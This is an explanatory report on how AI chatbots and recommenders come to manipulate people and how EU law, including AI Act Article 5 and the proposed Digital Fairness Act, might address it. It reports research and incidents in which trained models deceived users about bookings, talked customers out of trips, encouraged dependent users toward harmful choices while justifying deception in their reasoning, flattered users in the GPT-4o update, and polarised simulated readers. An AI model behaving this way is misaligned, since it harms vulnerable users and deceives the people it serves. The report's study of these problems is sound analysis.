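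The researchers then tried to prevent the problem by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before they were used for training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned instead to talk customers out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This is harder to detect than a lie about the booking, which the customer would have discovered at the airport.

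Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour, and the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much safer, so a developer who relied on benchmarks would have been falsely reassured.

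The experiments are limited because the users were language models, some of which the researchers had designed to reward harm. The trained models were also small even for 2024, although larger ones from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful behaviour, which seems a modest assumption. They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things occurred on platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because few platforms disclose how they train their models.

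### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, a version of the problem occurred in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model had become sycophantic, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

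OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the model's behaviour to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial by itself, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This early assessment doesn't establish how much the ratings alone contributed to the problem.

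Automated evaluations of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could delay a release. The safety tests that could delay one focused mainly on malicious users. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the ratings look good.

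The incident shows that a reward based on approval can contribute to behaviour that nobody requested, and that good average ratings can hide that behaviour. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users, so the incident does not confirm the 2% result.

One proposed remedy is to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI said it would. This should discourage flattery that people later regret, but Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that optimising over longer periods gives a system more opportunities to manipulate people, for example by gradually making them dependent. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges and found no significant increase in harm, though they attribute this result to unstable training.

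### How strongly do human ratings favour flattery?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study done mostly at Meta, suggests that human ratings favour flattery less than people often assume. It covers three datasets in which people had picked the best of two or more replies. They preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and the model ought to agree.

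The averages again hide wide variation. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the difference rose to 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment it was slightly negative, meaning annotators preferred that such users be corrected. The preference for agreement was also stronger in conversations where the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement. Whether a model learns flattery from ratings therefore depends on who gives them, on what subject and under what instructions, all of which a developer can change.

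Replacing human raters with a language model does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. When the grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when they played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it. A well-meant instruction can therefore reward flattery, but the experiment gives little indication of how often this happens in practice.

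This evidence weakens the claim that training on human feedback inevitably makes chatbots manipulative. It has little bearing on the susceptible 2%, because a few users can have a strong preference even when the average preference is weak.

### What "intent" can mean for a trained model

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on one definition of manipulation. They describe four features that a definition for AI systems might include:

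- **Incentive:** influencing people in this way would raise the system's reward during training.
- **Intent:** the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or want.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been.

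A system's incentive to manipulate, its covertness and the harm it causes are all hard to measure. The incentive appears in a causal diagram as a path from the system's outputs through the user's state of mind to the reward. But drawing the right diagram for a language model is difficult, and a system may never act on an incentive it has. Researchers could measure covertness by asking users what they noticed, but the question itself may prompt users to say they noticed something. Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system, and people disagree about which changes are for the worse.

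Intent causes the most difficulty for law. Carroll and colleagues use the word without implying that a system has a mind, and they stress that designers remain responsible. They use it to separate manipulation that happens by chance from manipulation that follows a systematic pattern. A definition without intent would cover a single odd reply that a model produced during exploration in training, but including intent means that someone has to prove it, and there is no agreed way to do so.

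One test for intent comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. They count an action as intended, roughly, if the system performed it, could have done something else, and had no better option according to its own goals and beliefs about the world. This test suits a program whose goals are written down, but it is hard to apply to a language model, whose goals, if it has any, are encoded in billions of numbers.

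Another method is to read the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues had their therapy model write out its thoughts before replying to users. The text almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, often while proposing to manipulate or deceive the user for their own good. Such text doesn't reliably reflect how a model arrives at its answer. A court might take it as proof of intent to manipulate, but a developer could equally cite it as evidence of good intentions.

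Testing behaviour seems more promising. Williams and colleagues gave the therapy model two copies of the same user that differed only in character traits, and the model encouraged the dependent copy but not the independent one. This shows a systematic pattern without any claim about the model's inner life. It does not show that the model planned its responses, since training could have produced a fixed habit of responding to signs of dependence. But the user is no better off if it was a habit, and the developer could have found the pattern either way.

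*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applied this approach to the draft law. It proposed that lawmakers interpret "purposefully" through incentives, intent and covertness. A technique would then be purposeful if the system uses it systematically to bring about some outcome, even if no person chose it.

### Does "purposefully" leave these cases out?

A company accused under Article 5(1)(a) could reject that interpretation and argue as follows:

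1. The ban covers a manipulative technique only if it is "purposefully" manipulative.
2. A technique is purposefully manipulative only if someone means it to manipulate.
3. When manipulation is a side effect of optimisation, no person means it to happen, because the developer asked only for approval or engagement.
4. A trained model cannot mean anything in the sense that the law requires, or at least nobody can prove that it does.
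5. The ban therefore does not cover manipulation that is a side effect of optimisation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks that the ban does apply has to reject at least one of them.

The law bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. This wording covers distortion that was not the objective, but it still requires the technique to be purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A company could therefore admit that its chatbot distorted people's decisions and still deny that it had used a purposefully manipulative technique.

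The words "or the effect" give an indirect reason to doubt that the ban requires deliberate manipulation. People who deliberately manipulate others are nearly always trying to change those people's behaviour, so if the ban required deliberate manipulation, "or the effect" would add almost nothing to "the objective". Courts generally prefer an interpretation in which every phrase adds something.

The European Commission's guidelines cover manipulation that no human intended. They name two ways in which a system can learn to manipulate. Its training data may contain many examples of manipulation, for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, or it may "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. The therapy chatbot learned to manipulate in the second way.

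The fourth premise also looks doubtful in EU law. The AI Act's definition of an AI system refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", and the Commission infers that a system may have a manipulative objective that nobody programmed, so it does not matter whether the system has a mind.

The first premise is correct but incomplete, because Article 5(1)(a) also covers subliminal and deceptive techniques. The Commission defines deceptive techniques by their objective or their effect, so a chatbot that falsely confirms a booking could qualify regardless of purpose. A company could argue that "purposefully" also applies to "deceptive", which the grammar allows. The filter that removed the lies would have left behaviour that is harder to prosecute this way, because what the chatbot says about the weather to talk customers out of a trip may be true.

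On the Commission's interpretation, the argument fails. It could still succeed in court, because the guidelines do not bind judges and the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly. It would also be a strong argument against a law that banned "purposeful manipulation" without mentioning effects.

Other areas of law show that a rule can work without requiring intent, though not always easily. Carroll and colleagues note that the United States requires intent for market manipulation, whereas the United Kingdom does not. Most American law on deceptive trade practices does not require intent either, but courts still treat proof of it as important evidence. A company that trained its chatbot only on user approval might therefore benefit from the lack of such proof, even where lack of intent is not a legal defence.

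### The exception for incidental manipulation

The company could use an exception in the guidelines to make its argument again. The European Commission does not consider manipulative behaviour purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The Future of Privacy Forum also reads this as two conditions, so precautions alone are not enough.

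"Incidental" makes more sense here if it means "unsystematic" rather than "unintended". The Commission has just said that unintended manipulation is covered, giving gamed human feedback as an example, so an exception for it would cancel the rule. Carroll and colleagues use "incidental" to mean "unsystematic", and this reading would separate the hotel bot's random errors from a learned sales trick. A chatbot that regularly encourages dependent users to take drugs while advising everyone else against it would then fall outside the exception, however rare such users are. To show this pattern, an authority would need to compare how the system treats different kinds of users, because a random sample of transcripts would contain few of the relevant conversations.

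Precautions matter even where the manipulation is systematic, because they are also relevant to whether the provider could have foreseen and prevented the harm. A provider might show that it mixed safety examples into its training, filtered out harmful conversations and obtained good benchmark scores, but Williams and colleagues found in 2024 that harm can continue despite each of these. The Commission expects safeguards to be "effective and verifiable", so good scores on tests that cannot detect targeted manipulation should count for little.

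The GPT-4o update would probably have fallen outside the ban, because it was fully available for only a few days and an authority would have had to show that significant harm was at least likely. Lack of intent would have been a poor defence, since the flattery was widespread and OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the release. A provider that trains on thumbs-up ratings today would find it harder still to call such behaviour unforeseeable, because OpenAI has publicly described how it happened.

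## Personalisation and the feedback between system and user

The therapy chatbot in the 2024 experiments learned to treat dependent users differently from everyone else. Most people would call this personalisation, a word that covers two processes. In tailoring, a system fits a message to what it knows about a person, such as their age or politics. In a feedback loop, a system learns from a person's behaviour, changes what it shows them, and then learns from behaviour it has helped to shape. Unlike tailoring, which can happen in a single message, a loop takes time, and it can change what a person wants even if no single message would persuade anyone.

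### How a loop shifts a preference

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants that the system serving them has caused. Suppose a video app serves someone who, given a free choice, would pick sensational videos 50% of the time. Each week the app shows 5 percentage points more sensational content than the user's current taste, because such videos attract a few extra clicks. The user's taste then moves a fifth of the way towards what the app has shown:

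new taste = old taste + 1/5 × (share shown − old taste)

In the first week, the app shows 55% and the user's taste rises to 51%. In the second, it shows 56% and taste rises to 52%. The app always shows 5 points more than the user's taste at the start of the week, so taste rises by 1 point a week and reaches 70% after 20 weeks. An engineer who compares each week with the one before will see a 1-point change, which looks like noise.

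Most of the rise happens because the app keeps adjusting. If it had shown 55% every week, the user's taste would have moved towards that figure and been just under 55% after 20 weeks. The feed is 5 points ahead of the user's taste in week 20, as it was in week 1, so anyone checking the app needs a fixed starting point for comparison.

The app's records also fit a more innocent explanation, that the user wanted 70% all along and the app took 20 weeks to detect it. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, notes that when an algorithm trains on behaviour it influences, it is hard to tell whether it is learning users' preferences or nudging them. The company could test this by keeping the feed at 50% for a randomly chosen comparison group, then letting all users choose freely from the same menu after 20 weeks. Both groups would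 choose about 70% if the app had only detected an existing taste, but the comparison group would still choose about 50% if the app had created it.

Even a proven shift may be harmless. If a music service leads a listener from pop to jazz, the listener may be grateful. Clicks don't show whether a shift is welcome, because people often look at things they would rather not be shown. The OECD article gives the example of a recovering alcoholic who does not want an algorithm to offer drinks. It also cites Molly Russell, a British teenager who died in 2017 after Instagram and Pinterest had shown her large amounts of material about depression and self-harm. The coroner found in 2022 that online content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way, which is narrower than the article's claim that the coroner held the algorithms responsible.

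### From recommender systems to chatbots with memory

Researchers first studied these loops in recommender systems, the software that selects posts and videos. Developers can reward such a system only for the next click, so that it gains nothing by changing the user. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this safeguard can fail when developers train several versions side by side and periodically copy the ones that score best, as they sometimes do. A version that happens to make its users easier to predict will score better later on, so it is more likely to be copied, even though every version is rewarded only for the next click. In a simple test game, adding this kind of selection could lead a program meant to maximise only immediate reward to give up an immediate reward for a later one. Krueger and colleagues proposed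 rotating the versions among different groups of users, so that none benefits from changes it has caused.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that plan ahead. Their program recommended political content to simulated readers whose opinions could change. Its reward was based only on engagement, but it learned to polarise readers with its early recommendations because polarised readers responded more reliably to later ones.

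Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to prevent such behaviour. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how an unreleased recommender would shift users' preferences. They compared the prediction with a shift they defined as safe, such as the one that would have occurred without the system's interference, and penalised the recommender for departing from it. In simulations, the recommender avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. This is the most useful of the three papers for a regulator because it treats preference shift as something a company can estimate before release. The baseline is the weak point, because few people's tastes have developed without any recommender.

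Simulated users change as their programmers specify, so none of this work shows how much real people change. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site resembling YouTube and varied the political slant of its recommendations for nearly 9,000 people. The effects on their opinions were small. This is evidence against the more alarming claims about recommenders, but the exposure was short, and a slow feedback loop would also have little effect at first.

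Glickman and Sharot (2025) did find a loop, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Their participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and answered "sad" about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on those answers said "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers then became more inclined to say "sad". Judging faces is very different from wanting things, but the experiment shows software amplifying a small human bias and passing the larger one on to other people.

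A chatbot with memory can form a feedback loop with its user without any retraining. It keeps notes about the user, or searches earlier chats, and fits its answers to what it finds. If someone complains about her sister and the chatbot takes her side, she will probably complain more freely next time, and the chatbot will record more grievances. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the chatbot's half of this loop by collecting two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and comparing models' answers with and without that history. Stored profiles of the user produced the largest increases in undue agreement, such as 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI reported after the GPT-4o incident that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither finding shows that users' views drift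 as a result. Measuring that would require randomly assigning people to use a chatbot with or without memory and following both groups for months.

### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

Much of the concern about tailored persuasion comes from experiments on Facebook. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports on advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. Advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. Critics objected that Facebook's software had selected who saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed from the start.

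Experiments with language models can avoid that problem by assigning messages at random, but their results conflict. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that tailoring helped (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*), while Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no benefit (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported a large advantage for a tailored chatbot (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*), but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported a very small one (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*).

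| Experiment | Participants | What the model knew | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz, Teeny and colleagues | 1,788, in seven sub-studies | One characteristic, such as a personality trait or political ideology | Mainly how persuasive people found short messages from ChatGPT | Matched messages did significantly better |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Demographic and political data | Support for a political position after one message from GPT-4 | Up 4.8 points with tailoring and 6.2 without, a difference that chance could explain |
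| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Details such as age, gender, education and political affiliation | Agreement after a short debate with GPT-4 or a person | Odds of higher agreement 81% greater with tailored GPT-4 than with a human opponent |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 | Information about the participant, used in the model's instructions or its training | Opinion after a conversation with one of 19 models | Tailoring added about 0.4 points on average |

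Much of the conflict arises because the studies compared different things. Matz, Teeny and colleagues mostly asked people to rate messages, and someone can find an advertisement appealing without changing their mind. The 81% in the debate experiment compares GPT-4 with personal data to people without it, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Without the data, GPT-4 did somewhat better than people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 81% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%.

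Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared AI conversations tailored to the user with untailored ones, in a sample of about 77,000 people. Their study gives the best estimate of how much tailoring helps AI change political opinions. Tailoring made the AI only slightly more persuasive, and how developers had trained and instructed the model mattered much more.

This evidence weakens the case for treating demographic tailoring as a special danger, but it is less relevant to feedback loops between system and user. The models in these experiments received a few facts from a questionnaire, whereas a chatbot with memory may be able to draw on years of private conversation. None of the four experiments let a system try out approaches on the same person for weeks and keep what worked. Their results are also averages, and the chatbot that learned to exploit 2% of its users would hardly have changed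 an average.

### "Behaviour" but not "preferences"

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers techniques that distort a person's behaviour and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, but it does not mention preferences. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* argued in 2023 that this leaves a loophole. Preferences and behaviour influence each other, so a system that learns what someone likes will treat them differently, which changes what they do and then what they like. A system could distort preferences first and cause harmful behaviour only much later, escaping the ban in the meantime. The paper proposed prohibiting systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" people's preferences.

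In week 20, the video app's user freely picks what they now like, and the authority has to decide what they would "otherwise" have picked. The answer depends on which earlier week the authority uses for comparison. Almost nothing has changed since week 19, but a fifth of all the user's viewing has changed since week 1. The Act does not settle which comparison is right.

Still, the loophole is narrower than the paper suggests. Article 5 sets no time limit, so if a shifted preference leads to a ruinous decision a year later, that decision is still distorted behaviour. The authority would have difficulty proving the connection after so long, and adding the word "preferences" would not help. The Act clearly does not cover a shift in preferences that never leads to significant harm.

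Whether the proposed amendment would cover such shifts depends on its wording. *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, a plain-language version of the 2023 paper, adds the condition that the distortion must be likely to cause significant harm. This would keep harmless shifts outside the ban, as they are now. Without the condition, the ban would be extremely broad, because the paper defines a preference as any mental process that produces a sense of liking or disliking. The requirement that the distortion be "purposeful" would exclude some cases, but not a music service that sets out to make people like jazz. A duty on large services to measure the shifts they cause would probably achieve more than the extra word, since nobody could prove a case under either wording without those measurements.

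*Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, instead widened the idea of harm to include harm to a person's time and to their right to an "un-manipulated opinion". Harm to time fits the video app well, because lost hours are the most obvious harm to users from a loop built on engagement. Parliament and the Council did not add either kind of harm to Article 5.

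### Weaknesses that belong to no listed group

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose vulnerability comes from age, disability or their social or economic situation. The Commission's original proposal also relied on groups, and Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised it for treating only certain groups as open to manipulation, when machine learning can find weaknesses specific to one person. A human manipulator may know a friend's compulsions or have read about common biases. A system can build a detailed profile of a stranger and adjust its appeal after every response, and it can do this to millions of people at once without fatigue.

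Cohen also points out that individual targeting is harder to expose, because nobody else sees a message composed for one person. By contrast, shoppers have learned why prices end in .99, because everyone sees the same prices and journalists write about them.

Franklin and his co-authors wanted the law to protect psychological differences directly. The OECD article on manipulation methods explains their view that a person is vulnerable if they differ from others on a measurable psychological trait in a way that someone can exploit. The 2023 paper mentions suggestibility and "nudgeability", meaning how easily the layout of a choice sways someone. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed covering "known or predicted personality traits". The paper considered this too narrow and recommended "psychological traits" instead, arguing that any list of particular traits would soon be out of date.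 The final Article 5(1)(b) mentions neither personality traits nor psychological traits.

Both criticisms have good replies. Cohen wrote about a draft that banned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of listed groups. The final Article 5(1)(a) also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques used on anyone, so a system that finds and exploits one person's weakness can fall under it. But a person outside the listed groups is still harder to protect, because Article 5(1)(a) requires more proof than Article 5(1)(b).

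Everybody is psychologically unusual in some respect. If any exploitable difference counted as a vulnerability, Article 5(1)(b) would protect the whole population, and its lighter burden of proof would no longer be reserved for those who most need it. The requirement of significant harm would still exclude most ordinary advertising, but a company would have little idea in advance whom it had to treat with special care.

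A rule could define exploitation by the system's behaviour rather than by a list of user traits. If a chatbot gives worse advice to a user who shows signs of dependence than to an otherwise identical user who does not, it is exploiting a weakness. An authority could test for this with pairs of simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did. The 2023 paper distinguishes exploiting an individual from exploiting a group. Limits on personal data help protect individuals, because a system has to learn something private about a person before it can exploit them. Such limits do little to protect a group, because the system needs only a tendency that many people share, such as the dislike of losses.

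### The average consumer

Consumer law has a similar difficulty. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is normally judged by its effect on the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A practice that distorts only the behaviour of less careful consumers is not unfair under this general test.

The Court of Justice considered this standard in 2024, in a case about the Italian bank Compass Banca. The bank had presented customers with insurance contracts as they signed for loans. The insurance was optional and covered risks unrelated to the loan, but according to the Italian Competition Authority, many customers thought the two were a single package. The authority fined the bank €4.7 million. An Italian court then asked whether the law should stop assuming that consumers are rational. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case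 C-646/22 Compass Banca*, describe the Court of Justice's answer as a cautious update. Under the ruling, the average consumer can have cognitive biases, but a bias alone does not make a practice unfair. Someone must "duly establish" that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently.

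The test works for the bank because every customer met the same sales technique. Suppose a shopping assistant learns that one customer overspends when she can't sleep, and sends her offers only at three in the morning. The average consumer would ignore an offer at that hour. The directive lets a court consider the average member of a vulnerable group, but it defines such groups by infirmity, age or credulity, which do not cover someone who sleeps badly.

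BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, proposes in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that the average consumer be redefined to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. CIPL (2026), a think tank on data policy, warns that rules based on categories of vulnerability would overlap with the GDPR and the Digital Services Act and create legal uncertainty. A simpler argument for keeping the average consumer is that a common benchmark lets courts judge similar practices alike and lets traders predict the result, but this argument is much weaker when every customer sees something different.

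### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU may soon change this test. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every Member State. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so probably not before 2028. The Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect much of the Union.

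The proposal keeps the average consumer standard but widens the exception for vulnerable people. Besides disability, age and credulity, Article 5(3) would recognise a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. A recent bereavement would presumably count, but the word "gravity" makes it doubtful that a run of sleepless nights would. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that online vulnerability depends on the situation and that exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.

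On personalisation itself, the proposal is narrower than its publicity. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal*, a web page introducing the package, lists "unfair personalisation targeting their vulnerabilities" among the problems it tackles. Before the proposal, as Osborne Clarke reported, the Commission's concerns included advertising that uses information about a person's emotional or financial distress. The articles themselves do less:

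- Article 12 bans advertising based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses especially sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.
- Article 13 bans personalised prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

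The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment also included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. Article 12 omits this ban, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. Traders would also have no duty to collect further data to find out who is vulnerable. This leaves a gap in coverage for systems that learn from behaviour. A shopping assistant could learn when a customer gives in without anyone at the company recording that she is vulnerable, and the company could truthfully say it did not know.

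Other parts of the proposal may partly fill the gap. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would bind every trader with an online interface, including providers of stand-alone chatbots, which the Digital Services Act does not cover. It is less clear whether "designing, organising or operating" an interface includes the sentences a chatbot writes. The general ban on unfair practices would still apply to those sentences, but only in commercial dealings, so a chatbot that gradually shifts its users' politics would not be covered unless it also served a commercial purpose.

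The change most relevant to feedback loops is to the definition of a transactional decision, which would expressly include a decision to continue using a service. Keeping someone watching could then be an unfair practice even if they never buy anything. The impact assessment's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year includes the value of lost time. Lost time was one of the harms Franklin and colleagues had wanted the AI Act to recognise.

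Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. It mainly requires companies to let users switch them off. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the public consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, warns against going too far in that direction because intrusive rules could push vulnerable users towards less safe, unregulated services.

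An off switch is a reasonable remedy for a feature that people dislike but can't resist. It does much less about a preference shift, because by week 20 the user of the video app likes what the app shows them and has no reason to look for the switch.

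## Persuasion in live conversation and the pace of release

The video app needs months to change its user's taste, but a chatbot can adjust its argument within a minute because the user tells it what was wrong with its last answer. A leaflet in favour of a bypass can't address a reader's worry about the woods on the route unless the text already covers it. A chatbot arguing for the same road can answer her with figures on replanting, then discuss the cost if she brings that up next.

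Canvassers do this too, but one door at a time. The professionals whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. If 500 million people each talked to a chatbot once a week, the chatbot would hold 10,000 conversations in about 12 seconds.

### Rosenberg's control loop

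Louis Rosenberg, a researcher at the company Unanimous AI, compares a persuasive chatbot to a thermostat. A thermostat has a target temperature. It measures the room, turns the heating up or down, and measures again, which engineers call a control loop. In *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023), the target is something that a sponsor wants the user to buy or believe, the measurements are the user's reactions, and the chatbot's tactics take the place of the heating. The argument runs roughly as follows:

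1. A company or government can give a conversational system an aim.
2. The system can observe the user's reactions as they talk, from their words and, with a microphone or camera, from their voice and face.
3. It can adjust its tactics to those reactions, which makes it more persuasive.
4. By repeating this, within one conversation and over many, it learns what works on each user and gradually maximises its influence.
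5. The user cannot keep up, because the system knows far more and its apparent personality reveals nothing about it.
6. Existing rules for traditional and social media do not deal with this, so regulators should ban platforms from "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes.

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, extends the argument to smart glasses. The glasses could show the wearer a simulated couple praising a car at the next café table, and change what the couple talks about whenever the wearer's attention drifts.

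Companies can give a chatbot an aim, as researchers do with a few lines of instructions, and chatbots can respond to what users write. Rosenberg expects much of the danger to come from systems that read users' voices, faces and pupils, but none of the experiments described here tested such a system.

Evidence is mixed on whether adjusting to the user makes a system more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found little benefit from tailoring. It also found that conversation moved opinions further than a 200-word message did, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people also read much more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that interaction persuaded people more than a single generic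 message.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also built something close to Rosenberg's controller. They trained a scoring model on about 56,000 conversations to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much a possible next reply would change the person's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. Selecting replies this way added 2.3 points on a 100-point scale to the persuasive effect of two open models, but only about 0.6 points for leading commercial models. The open models also made more factual claims when the scoring model chose their replies, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from responding to the individual.

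Rosenberg's proposed ban on closing the loop for persuasive purposes would also forbid helpful conversations. As he says himself, people usually call the steps in that loop a conversation, and a chatbot that helps someone stop smoking has to hear her objections and adjust its next reply. His narrower suggestion, to stop platforms tracking emotional reactions through voice, face or other biometrics, would still allow ordinary argument. In *Worried about AI?*, Rosenberg also complains that the AI Act never mentions "conversational AI". This matters less than he suggests, because the ban in Article 5 applies to chatbots whether or not it names them.

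### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether people can persuade as well as AI. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

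| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, on policies they had chosen | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
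| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the policies | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but left AI 4.1 points ahead. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

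AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

This supports Rosenberg's view that AI can outmatch people, but not his explanation. The slowed-down AI could still read and adapt to every objection, as its human rivals could, but it only matched them. AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts. None of these studies tested the loop directly by showing a second group the same messages without letting them reply.

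The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation effect had disappeared after about four and a half months.

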